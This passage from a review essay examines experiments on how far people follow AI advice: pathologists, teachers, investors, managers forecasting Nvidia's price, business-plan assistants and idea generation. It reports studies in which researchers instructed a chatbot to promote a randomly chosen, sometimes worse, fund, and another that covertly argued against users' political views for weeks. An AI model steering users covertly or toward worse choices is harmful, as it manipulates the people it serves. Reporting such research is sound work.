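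The experts gave the AI a mean weight of 0.51 on a variant of the weight of advice, which divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining to the advice. In a regression, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55. Both figures for the AI are higher than the roughly 30 percent that people typically move toward advice in the research Rosbach and colleagues cite.

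Both are probably too high, though, because no group made a second estimate without the AI. The variant ignores the direction of a change, so even a chance move away from the AI's estimate counts as reliance on it. The regression avoids that problem but can still overstate reliance, because an expert who badly misjudges an image the first time will tend to come closer to the truth on a second look, and so closer to any accurate prediction, whether or not they see it.

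Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether the experts placed each image on the correct side of 25 percent tumor cells, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 67 of 560 assessments, experts switched sides to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a right answer in 38, so more switches did harm than good, even though the AI made the estimates more accurate on average. The paper's automation bias rate of 7 percent is the 38 harmful switches divided by all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate would be higher if it covered only cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

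Another experiment tested whether experts treat a mistake differently when they think an AI made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. They randomly attributed the grade to a colleague or an AI system. The work deserved 8 in a "harsh" version of the task and 2 in a "lenient" one. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out.

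In the harsh version, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had suggested the 5, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. That gap is 0.20 points, or 14 percent, larger under the AI label. The paper's headline figure of 22 percent comes from a regression that estimated the difference at 0.30 points. In the lenient version, the label made no statistically significant difference.

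The label therefore mattered less than the remaining error, which was about half of the original three points whichever label the teachers saw. It is unclear how much of that error came from the suggested grade, because no teachers graded the work without a suggestion. Some may have disagreed with the researchers about what grade the work deserved.

Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the label's effect in the harsh version to teachers seeing the AI as able and responsible. But the teachers answered questions about these views after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

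### Advice that argues for one side

A chatbot can give reasons for its recommendation and answer objections. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment on the effects of this, run from the University of Bayreuth. Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 played investors. Each investor decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3 percent.

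Which fund is better depends on the amount invested. Leaving aside index returns, which are the same for both funds, an investor who puts in 50 units keeps (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units with the first fund and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 with the second. An investor who puts in 100 units keeps 89.2 with the first and 91.2 with the second. For a given investment, the better fund pays more whatever the index does, so the researchers could identify mistakes without knowing how much risk an investor was willing to take.

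Some investors had to chat with GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. Half of these investors were told nothing about who provided the chatbot. The other half were told that their bank provided it and would earn a bonus if they chose a particular fund, but not which one. Each investor in a third group chatted with another participant, who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund. Without advice, 63.7 percent of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how many did so with each adviser.

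| Adviser | When the adviser promoted the better fund | When the adviser promoted the worse fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by almost 24 percentage points or cut it by 29, depending on what it promoted. The investors did not know about its instructions, so it was reasonable for them to trust it. When the researchers simply asked the same model to identify the better fund, it was right 99 percent of the time.

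The investors followed the bank's chatbot as closely as the neutral one, which is harder to defend. A known conflict of interest is a reason to give advice less weight, so if they gave the neutral chatbot the right weight, they relied too much on the bank's. They also had little reason to check the advice carefully, since at 50 or 100 units the worse fund cost them only about 2 percent of what they would have received from the fund.

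Human advisers had less influence than the chatbot. The gap was narrower, but still present, in a smaller test with 200 people who said they worked as financial advisers. Greubel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot argued more persuasively. Their evidence is a persuasiveness score that GPT-5 mini gave each conversation, so the model was partly scoring its own output.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the cause of AI's advantage, from four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, apparently because they could supply more information faster. After coaching, the human experts matched an AI limited to human writing speed and length. In the Bayreuth experiment, however, the chatbot's longer replies and other measured features of its language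 explained little of its advantage, so the cause may differ between tasks.

In an experiment with 3,160 people, one openly persuasive conversation changed opinions of an economic policy far more than eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of the policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had the openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

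This is evidence against a large, slow influence that users do not notice. The design may explain part of the difference, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, and the open conversation took place at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate about politics. This is less reassuring for organizations, because a manager who asks a chatbot which project to fund has already started the open conversation and may have no settled opinion to defend. The experiment also leaves open whether people come to trust a system more after months of useful answers.

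### What makes people follow advice more or less

**Time pressure.** The pathologists relied on the AI somewhat more when they had only ten seconds. Their mean weight on the variant measure rose from 0.48 to 0.54. They made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in these cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. In Shaw and Nave's second study, with 485 people, a 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles but no more reliant on the chatbot. They consulted it on 50 percent of puzzles with the limit and 54 percent without. They followed its wrong answers 72 percent of the time with the limit and 75 percent without.

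The results may differ because the pathologists saw the AI's estimate automatically, whereas asking a chatbot takes time. If so, time pressure would make managers rely more on recommendations that appear automatically, but not necessarily ask for more of them. Both experiments created time pressure with countdowns, however, and Rosbach and colleagues point out that in clinics it usually comes from a heavy caseload, which may affect people differently.

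None of these experiments randomly varied whether people saw the advice before or after forming their own view. The most direct evidence that timing matters is still the study by Yin and colleagues, in which physicians were most accurate when they made their own diagnosis first.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. The estimated difference in reliance between those with under five years of experience and those with over fifteen was 0.18 on the variant measure. Higher confidence in an unaided estimate was also associated with slightly less reliance, while higher confidence in the final, AI-assisted estimate was associated with more. Pathologists who felt sure of their final estimate may have questioned the AI less, but agreeing with the AI may also have made them feel sure.

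Among the teachers, the results for expertise are less consistent. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article about the grading experiment, reports that younger teachers, teachers with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were among the least likely to correct a harsh AI grade. Only the finding about younger teachers fits the pathologists' results. Experience in a job may therefore protect people against bad advice even if general education and familiarity with computers do not. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

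**Incentives and feedback.** Shaw and Nave's third study, with 450 people, produced the clearest improvement in telling good advice from bad. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 percent of the time, against 20 percent for the other participants, and followed its right answers slightly more often, 92 percent against 88. Collins observes that in the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, by contrast, the groups that followed less bad advice also followed less good advice.

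The study does not show whether the money or the feedback caused the result. If it was the feedback, there is little reason to expect the same result in strategic choices, where feedback comes late if at all.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's biases. A signal of doubt can also make people less likely to follow good advice. Rastogi and colleagues gave one group of workers more time for a model's low-confidence predictions without explaining why. This group agreed with the model's high-confidence predictions 84 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent in groups whose time did not depend on confidence. The researchers suspect that the workers took the extra time as a sign that the model was worse than it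 was.

### Advice that reduces human bias

People also make mistakes without AI, and advice can correct them. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began as a unit of the British government. In August 2025, BIT asked 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States a series of questions that tend to produce well-known biases. One group had no AI. A second could consult a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth had to use a version of the chatbot that BIT had instructed to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

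The group that had to use the ordinary chatbot showed much less bias on three of the four main tests:

- **Sunk costs:** Participants chose between a hotel room they had already booked for a meeting and a better, free room in a library. Having paid a large fee instead of a small deposit raised the share who stayed with the hotel by 29 points without AI, and by 16 points with it.
- **Outcome bias:** Participants imagined being a taxi driver whose passenger had missed a flight after they took the more reliable of two routes. Without AI, this bad luck raised the share who would switch to the less reliable route by 32 points, compared with people whose passenger had arrived on time. With AI, it raised the share by 10 points.
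- **Anchoring:** Participants estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day, after comparing the figure with 100 or 50,000. Moving from the low anchor to the high one raised the median answer by 24,000 without AI and by 2,000 with it. The anchoring index therefore fell from about 0.48 to 0.04.

The anchoring result probably depends on the question. A chatbot can supply the true figure, about 9,900, so people may have been as easy to anchor as before but had a much better number to start from. A company cannot look up next year's sales in a new market this way.

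On the fourth test, the advice made participants more susceptible to a decoy. They chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive package that included the print edition. Some also saw the decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as the package, which is meant to make the package look like a bargain. The decoy made participants who had to use the chatbot more likely to choose the package, but not those without AI. In BIT's own tests, the chatbot correctly described the decoy as a sales trick and then recommended the package as the most logical choice.

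Encouraging reflection worked less well than giving advice. The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce the sunk-cost effect, and it reduced outcome bias less than the ordinary chatbot did. It made people's answers to a separate pair of moral dilemmas more consistent, but only when they saw the dilemmas in one of the two possible orders. A prompt to reflect may help people notice that two cases are alike, but it does not give them facts or arguments they lack.

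Participants also dropped out more often in the chatbot groups. The share who finished was 94 percent without AI, 83 percent with the optional chatbot, 70 percent with the compulsory one and 65 percent with the reflective one. Those who stayed may have been less prone to bias from the start, but this is unlikely to explain the whole effect. If the compulsory chatbot had not reduced outcome bias, the 30 percent who left would have needed an average outcome bias of about 83 points to bring the group's average up to 32.

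BIT then took the chatbot away and asked everyone new questions about sunk costs and decoys. The groups no longer differed significantly. The advice had improved some of the earlier answers, but people showed no sign of having learned to avoid the biases on their own.

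## Experiments with managers and executives

Executives know more about investments than the students and online workers in most laboratory experiments, and they are used to advice from people with their own interests. This knowledge and experience could protect them against a bad recommendation. A few experiments have given managers strategic tasks, but in most of these tasks there was no way to tell which choice was right.

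### Investments recommended by an imaginary AI

Two studies from 2021, before ChatGPT came out, used vignettes, short descriptions of an imaginary situation. Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, asked 150 senior executives to decide on an investment in research and development. All received the same advice, but some read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from people.

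When the executives thought the advice came from an AI, they responded more favorably to it and had a higher opinion of the decision. Keding and Meissner say this is because the executives trusted the AI adviser more than the human one and saw a decision process that used AI as more structured.

The experiment could not show the "overreliance" named in the title. An executive who believed that AI systems judge such projects better than human advisers was right to give the AI's advice more weight, and because the investment was imaginary, no outcome could prove that belief wrong. The comparison also measures only the extra influence of the AI label. If executives had followed both advisers blindly, the two groups would have made the same choices and the experiment would have found no effect.

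The result contradicts earlier research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. The design may explain the difference, because the executives received a single piece of advice from an imaginary AI and never saw it make a mistake. Few executives in 2021 can have had much experience asking AI for strategic advice, so they were probably reacting to their idea of it. Executives who have since used chatbots for years might trust AI more or less than those in the study did.

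In a related study, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, Meissner and Keding told 140 senior executives in the United States that an AI system had recommended investing in a new technology. They asked the executives how likely they were to invest, how much money they would commit and how much AI input they wanted. They also compared four decision styles. Rational executives work through a choice logically, intuitive ones act on feeling, dependent ones look for support from others, and avoidant ones put the decision off.

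Executives with some decision-making styles invested up to 18 percent more than others after receiving the same AI recommendation. Rational executives were reluctant to give up control, while avoidant ones were happy to let the AI decide. "We make entirely different choices based on identical AI input," Meissner told CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology executives.

All 140 executives saw the recommendation, however, so the study cannot show whether it changed their decisions. If rational executives committed $10 million and avoidant ones $11.8 million, for example, both groups might have committed those sums without any advice. The 18 percent difference would then reflect their appetite for investment, and the AI would have had no influence. Keding's comment in ESCP Business School's *To successfully integrate AI into strategic decision-making processes* is consistent with this explanation,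 since he observes that people behave in the same patterns whether or not AI is involved.

Meissner and Keding sort the executives into skeptics, who reject the AI's advice, interactors, who weigh it against their own view, and delegators, who largely leave the decision to the AI. They warn that skeptics may overestimate themselves and that delegators may take unjustified risks. Both warnings are plausible, but in this vignette, too, nobody could tell whether skeptics or delegators chose better.

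### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives a recent price chart of the chipmaker Nvidia and asked each to forecast the share price one month ahead, so that the forecasts could later be checked against the actual price. Half of the participants, chosen at random, then discussed the stock in small groups, while the other half consulted ChatGPT and were not allowed to talk to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

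*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the two halves of the group started with similar forecasts. Those who then consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the forecasts made after consulting ChatGPT proved less accurate than the same people's first forecasts, while discussion had made forecasts significantly more accurate.

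This is the clearest case in which AI changed managers' judgment and made it worse. It is much weaker evidence that AI generally makes managers' forecasts worse, because all the forecasts were for one stock and their errors depended on the same few price movements. The table shows how much this matters, assuming for illustration that the first forecasts averaged $140.

| | Average forecast | Error if the price ends at $130 | Error if the price ends at $150 |
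|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | $140.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| After ChatGPT | $145.11 | $15.11 | $4.89 |
| After discussion | $137.80 | $7.80 | $12.20 |

ChatGPT appears to harm judgment and discussion appears to help when the lower price is used, but the same two shifts would have supported the opposite conclusion with the higher price. Nvidia's price can easily move by $10 in either direction within a month for reasons that no adviser could have foreseen. Hundreds of participants make the estimate of the shift more precise, but testing whether the shift was a good idea requires more stocks.

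The comparison also combines two differences, since participants had either ChatGPT or colleagues to consult, but not both. Discussion has a statistical advantage. If four people's errors are unrelated, the average of their forecasts has half the typical error of one forecast, so people who move toward the group's average usually become more accurate even if the discussion produces no new insight. Participants with ChatGPT had only one other source to draw on. Adding a group that reconsidered its forecasts with neither, and another that had both, would have shown how much ChatGPT and discussion each contributed.

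The researchers treated forecasts with decimals, such as $142.37 instead of $142, as a sign of overconfidence. These became more common after people consulted ChatGPT and less common after discussion. But decimals are an indirect measure of confidence. A participant who copies a precise figure from a chatbot, or averages it with their own, will produce decimals without feeling any surer, and a group that agrees on a figure will tend to choose a round one. The increase in decimals might therefore show that people adopted the chatbot's numbers, which is closer to anchoring than to overconfidence.

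Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the results. ChatGPT had no current market data and may have extrapolated from Nvidia's past rise. Its detailed and confident answers may have impressed the executives, and access to such a tool may have made them feel better informed than they were. People in groups, by contrast, may have held back from extreme forecasts for fear of looking naive. The experiment did not vary these factors separately, so it cannot show which of them mattered. ChatGPT's share price forecasts may also have been optimistic to begin with.

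The missing market data makes the result less relevant to current chatbots, which can look up prices and news. But it makes the executives' behavior more interesting, because a short conversation with the model moved their forecasts by several dollars even though a model that does not know today's price has little to add to a forecast for next month.

### Writing a strategy with AI help

*Beyond Black Boxes*, a *Strategy Science* paper by a team including Camuffo and Gambardella, tested whether AI helps people develop a business plan, and whether a system built for strategy works better than a general chatbot. The system, called Aristotle, guides users through a "theory of value", an explanation of why a venture should succeed. The full version has ten specialized AI assistants, but the experiment used three: one to suggest theories, one to explain and coach, and one to pass each message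 to the right assistant.

In December 2024, the researchers recruited managers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded 373 of 1,349 people for failing checks on attention, consistency or comprehension, which left 976. The remaining participants had an average of four years of managerial experience, so most were far less experienced than the senior executives in the vignette studies.

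Participants watched a three-minute video on theories of value and then wrote at least 250 words on how a new technology company could profitably halve restaurant food waste in five years. They also estimated their plan's chance of success and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. In the second stage, they revised the plan, estimate and rating alone, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, or with Aristotle, which ran on the same model. Both AI groups saw the name Aristotle on the screen, so the name could not cause a difference between them. Two experts who did not know which group a plan came from rated all 1,952 first and revised plans.

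The table shows how much more each AI group's figures rose than the figures of people who revised alone. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Participants | Assistant | Own estimate of success (points) | Experts' estimate of success (points) | Experts' quality rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 976 | GPT-4o | +1.7 | +6.2* | +0.26* |
| All 976 | Aristotle | +3.3* | −0.9 | −0.03 |
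| 113 with a PhD | GPT-4o | +4.7* | +15.9* | +0.55 |
| 113 with a PhD | Aristotle | +8.4* | +5.0 | +0.16 |
| 184 with at least ten years as managers | GPT-4o | +0.8 | +6.2 | +0.20 |
| 184 with at least ten years as managers | Aristotle | +4.0 | +5.2 | +0.42* |

The experts thought the plans were better after managers used GPT-4o, and these users' optimism rose by less than the experts' estimates did. Aristotle's users also became more optimistic, although the experts thought their plans were no better than before. Confidence rose by about 0.2 on the seven-point scale with either assistant. On average, the GPT-4o group had some reason to be more confident, but the Aristotle group had no apparent reason.

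However, AI added to an overconfidence that participants already had. Before anyone had help, they gave their plans an average 63 percent chance of success, which is very high for a start-up that has to halve food waste and make a profit within five years. People who revised their plans alone raised that estimate by another 5 points.

The researchers highlight the experienced managers, whose plans improved significantly with Aristotle. The summary of *Beyond Black Boxes* adds that these managers improved "without confidence inflation", but the detailed results show that their confidence rose by 0.385 on the seven-point scale, more than in the sample as a whole. It is more accurate to say that both their confidence and the quality of their plans increased.

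The results also do not establish that Aristotle suits experienced managers better than GPT-4o does. Its estimated advantage is 0.22 rating points, about equal to the standard error of either estimate. The researchers also tested eight outcomes for each of two assistants in each of the three sets of participants in the table, making 48 tests. If AI had no effect, two or three of those tests would be significant by chance, and the experienced managers' improvement was only just significant.

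Aristotle made participants with PhDs far more optimistic but did not significantly improve their plans, which the researchers call an "expertise trap". With 113 people in three groups, however, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The experts' estimate of success rose by 5.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −6 to +16. The participants' own estimate rose by 8.4 points, which is within that range, so the data cannot rule out that their increased optimism was justified.

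The two kinds of user may differ because they used Aristotle differently. PhD holders asked it to do the whole task in 34 percent of their messages, compared with 22 percent for other users, and 64 percent of PhD holders sent only one message. Experienced managers more often asked Aristotle to evaluate or refine what they had written. Asking for criticism of one's own plan may produce better results than asking for a plan. But the participants chose how to use the system, and managers who ask for criticism may also be better at revising without it.

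The meaning of "better" also depends on the raters. Nobody founded any of these start-ups, so the experts judged how promising a text looked, and a chatbot can improve the writing more than the idea behind it. The experts' quality ratings and estimates of success were almost the same measure, correlating at 0.92 for the first plans. Separate ratings by two language models also showed a small gain in quality from GPT-4o, although models may rate text higher when another model helped to write it.

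Aristotle's poor average result is weak evidence about purpose-built systems in general. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by using a simple problem, participants less reliable than senior executives, and a stripped-down version of the system. Users sent about two messages on average, so the system had little chance to coach them.

### A registered test with a real acquisition

*Beyond Black Boxes* describes its trial as exploratory, so the subgroup results are hypotheses for a later experiment. One such experiment is planned in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record the designs of randomized trials. Managers from medical technology and biotechnology companies were to evaluate a real acquisition with web search alone, with ChatGPT running GPT-5.4, or with Aristotle.

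The researchers changed their plan before the trial's scheduled start in April 2026. In October 2025, they planned to include 300 managers and use experts' ratings of the written strategy as a main outcome, and they predicted that Aristotle would beat ChatGPT. In the revised plan, they include at least 400 managers and predict that ChatGPT will have the larger effect, because they expect more managers to use ChatGPT than Aristotle when assigned to it. They also dropped the experts' ratings as a main outcome and added a comparison of the managers' forecasts with what happens to the acquired business.

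That comparison uses the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A manager who gives the acquisition an 80 percent chance of success scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The score will cover seven objectives that the company's board set for the three years after the deal closed in November 2025, so it will not be available before late 2028.

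Measuring forecasts against results is clearly better than rating how convincing a plan looks. But every manager evaluates the same acquisition, so the trial will have the same weakness as the Nvidia experiment. If the business does well, the more optimistic group will score better, whether or not it reasoned better. Twenty acquisitions with twenty managers each would separate optimism from good judgment far better than one acquisition with 400 managers, although it would be hard to persuade twenty companies to supply the details.

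### Strategic decisions under time limits

Managers often consult AI because they are short of time. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this with 348 participants. The experiment examined how people picture a strategic problem (their mental representations) and their ability to anticipate how a situation will develop (their strategic foresight).

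Using a language model gave participants a broader but shallower picture of the problem and increased information overload. Kanis and colleagues found no improvement in foresight.

This result suggests that companies may misjudge AI advice. A manager would probably credit the AI with improving a planning paper that covered twelve risks instead of five, because the longer list looks more thorough. But it may not lead to a better forecast if the author has not worked out how the risks affect one another. The result also suggests that a wider view may not protect people from anchoring. Seeing more considerations could help someone find reasons against a recommendation, but only if they have time to think them through.

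### Better judgment and greater confidence

GPT-4o improved business plans but ChatGPT worsened share price forecasts, probably because the AI had more useful information to offer on the plans. A general model can supply plenty of information about how start-ups make money and why restaurants waste food, which managers can use to fill gaps in a plan. Without market data, a model can supply almost nothing useful about next month's share price. If managers move some way toward any fluent advice, their plans will improve and their forecasts will get worse. That would match the laboratory evidence that people follow good and bad advice too similarly. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly, because none gave the same managers both good and bad advice on the same kind of task.

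The findings on confidence are more consistent. The executives in the R&D vignette thought more highly of decisions that used AI, participants in the food waste experiment became surer of their plans with either assistant, and the Nvidia forecasts became more precise. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, access to a chatbot also raised participants' confidence. A manager's confidence after consulting an AI is therefore poor evidence that the decision improved. A company that evaluates its AI system by asking managers whether it helped them decide will probably get a favorable answer whether or not their decisions improved.

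None of these experiments isolates anchoring in the strict sense. The vignettes had no standard for how far executives should have moved. In the Nvidia experiment, the advice probably deserved little weight, so anchoring is a reasonable interpretation, but calculating the weight people gave it would require the figures ChatGPT supplied in each conversation. The food waste experiment measured how good the revised plans were, not how closely they followed the AI's suggestions.

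### What a vignette leaves out

Alekseev and Strobel (2026) arrange experiments on AI by the kind of AI they use, from commercial systems such as ChatGPT to vignettes in which "AI" is only a label. A label gives the researcher full control because every participant receives the same advice. But participants cannot question the adviser, check its sources or learn over several months that it tends to be wrong about a certain kind of project. Vignettes also leave out most of the context of a strategic choice at work, and these omissions bias the result in different directions.

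A vignette is only a few paragraphs long, and the AI's recommendation may be its most informative part. At work, an executive also knows which supplier is unreliable and why the last project failed. If this knowledge halves the executive's typical error, from twice the AI's to the same size, the best weight on the AI's forecast falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Vignettes may therefore overstate how far executives follow AI in their own business, even if executives respond sensibly in both settings.

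Low stakes would also make an experiment overstate the influence of advice, because executives who will not lose any money have little reason to look for flaws in it. The food waste experiment paid double to the best third of participants, but that bonus is small compared with having a career at stake. Low stakes do not necessarily distort a comparison between AI and human advice, however. If they make executives more willing to accept advice from both by the same amount, the difference stays the same.

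Accountability could lead managers to examine AI advice more carefully, because they have to justify their decisions. It may also lead them to follow the advice for protection, since a manager who overrides a documented recommendation and fails has more to explain than one who followed it. Meissner and Keding describe delegators as using AI as a personal insurance policy of this kind. A vignette would miss this motive because participants face no consequences if the decision fails, so it would understate how often managers follow AI at work. The strength of this motive presumably depends on whether a company punishes bad results or departures from the recommendation.

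A colleague who disagrees can correct a manager who relies too much on a chatbot. But a manager can also bring the chatbot's ranking to a meeting, where it becomes everyone's starting point. An experiment that tests people alone would then understate the ranking's influence. If several people at the meeting have asked the same chatbot beforehand, they may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

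Meissner and Keding recommend team decisions to counter individual bias, and Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining AI with human discussion, but neither research team tested its recommendation. The vignette studies examined executives one at a time, and no one in the Nvidia experiment could both use ChatGPT and talk with colleagues. A test would have to compare many group discussions held with and without AI.

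## How AI changes which options are considered

The executives in these experiments were given their options, such as one technology to invest in or one share price to forecast. In an organization, someone first has to decide what the problem is, collect ideas for solving it and discard most of them. AI can influence each of these stages, and so change which options reach the final comparison.

### Framing the problem

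When an AI system gives an answer without reasons, people may try to make sense of the answer instead of solving the problem. *Sensemaking and AI* (Di Prisco and Dello Russo, 2026) reports three experiments on this, in which participants completed number series and explained the rule behind each one. The first two puzzles taught them to expect rising numbers. After the third, the researchers told half of the participants that their answer was wrong, whatever they had written. On the fourth, some could see an answer from an AI that had supposedly been right 70 percent of the time in earlier tests. The AI's answer, 4, 12, 40, 28, 36, broke the rising pattern, although rising solutions such as 4, 12, 16, 28, 44 were also valid.

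The first experiment had 193 participants, all employed graduates, and 93 of them saw the AI's answer. Of those 93, 27 adopted it, and 24 of the 27 could not explain the answer. The odds of adopting it were about three times as high among people who had just heard that their previous answer was wrong, though the 95 percent confidence interval was wide (1.1 to 8.1).

For many of those 24 people, adopting the AI's answer was probably a bad bet. The researchers had announced that a right answer without an explanation would earn only half the bonus, so adopting the answer of an AI that was right 70 percent of the time would earn 35 percent of the bonus on average. Participants could expect to earn more by giving their own answer if they could explain it and thought it more than 35 percent likely to be right. But those who believed their method had just failed may have put their chances lower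 than that.

In the second experiment, 50 management students solved the puzzles while thinking aloud, and the researchers timed each part of their reasoning. Students who had heard that their third answer was wrong spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the AI's answer, compared with 41 seconds for the others. Of the 11 students who adopted the AI's answer, 7 spent the rest of their time trying to make sense of it and never looked for another solution. Di Prisco and Dello Russo call this "problematization pivoting". One student said, "I had to primarily focus on justifying the artificial intelligence's answer." A planning team would do the same if it spent a meeting working out why a chatbot had ranked a project fourth and never asked what else could meet the same need.

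The third experiment tested how a wrong AI answer affects performance. All 163 participants heard that their third answer was wrong. Of those who then saw no AI answer, 90 percent solved the fourth puzzle, compared with 65 percent of those who saw an AI answer that followed no rule. Everyone who saw an unexpected AI answer that did follow a rule gave a valid solution, partly because the AI's own answer counted as one.

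No group received the same odd answer from a person, so the effect may not be specific to AI. It is also unclear how often the effect occurs in strategic work, where managers can ask a chatbot for its reasons. Asking for considerations instead of an answer may have the opposite effect. In the experiment by Kanis and colleagues, a language model gave people a broader but shallower picture of a strategic problem.

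### Generating ideas

In the best-known experiment on AI and the diversity of ideas, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*) asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some writers could get one story idea from GPT-4, some could get up to five, and the rest had no AI. Another 600 people rated the stories as more creative when the writer had access to AI ideas, especially if the writer was not very creative to begin with. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more alike.

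These two findings are compatible. A writer with a weak idea can improve their story by replacing the idea with a decent one from the AI. But if the AI gives many writers variations on the same idea, their stories will contain fewer distinct ideas overall.

This loss can outweigh the gain, because a company usually needs a few excellent ideas more than it needs a high average. Suppose ten managers each propose a project, and experts would score such projects at 50 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the ten projects are unrelated and their scores follow a normal distribution, the best one will score about 65. Now suppose AI help raises the average to 55, but the ten proposals are versions of only three projects. The best of the three will score about 63, which is 2 points lower than without AI. If the proposals had covered five distinct projects, the best would have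 scored about 67, and the company would have gained.

Most later evidence also shows a loss of diversity. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalyzed experiments in which ChatGPT had made individual ideas more creative. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine of those with ChatGPT independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled 28 studies. On average, the ideas of people who worked with AI were 0.27 standard deviations more creative but 0.86 standard deviations less diverse.

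AI does not always reduce the diversity of ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked more than 800 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants, ChatGPT or both. Seeing many AI examples made the group's ideas more diverse but did not make individual ideas more creative, which is the reverse of Doshi and Hauser's result.

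The way people received the AI's ideas may explain the difference. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, participants saw a few AI ideas as examples and then had to think of their own. People who ask a chatbot to solve the task can adopt its answer, and others who ask the same question will probably get a similar one. If so, a company might keep more variety by asking a chatbot once for fifty ideas and giving each of ten managers a different five than by letting the managers ask separately. It could also collect the managers' own ideas before showing them the AI's.

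AI can broaden each person's ideas while making different people's ideas more alike. In an experiment with product developers at Procter & Gamble, described in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026), research staff who worked without AI tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced proposals that balanced the two. This is a clear improvement for a researcher who had never considered the market. But a company that used to receive two kinds of proposal from its departments might now receive only one, and lose very technical ideas that get toned down for balance.

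### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

Screening has the best evidence of the three stages, because one field experiment used real proposals and randomly varied the AI's advice. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report it in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, and an earlier working paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describes the full design. They worked with MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology organization that runs competitions for ventures tackling social problems. The researchers randomly selected 48 of the 531 proposals submitted to its 2024 health competition.

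In the study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject a proposal. They made some decisions without AI, some with GPT-4's verdict alone, and some with its verdict and written reasons. Each evaluator worked under two of these three conditions, in random order, with a countdown of two and a half minutes per proposal. Seventy-two evaluators were staff, reviewers or affiliates of MIT Solve, and 156 were students or recent graduates. Business undergraduates taking part for course credit made up 113 of the 228, although news coverage has described all the evaluators as experienced.

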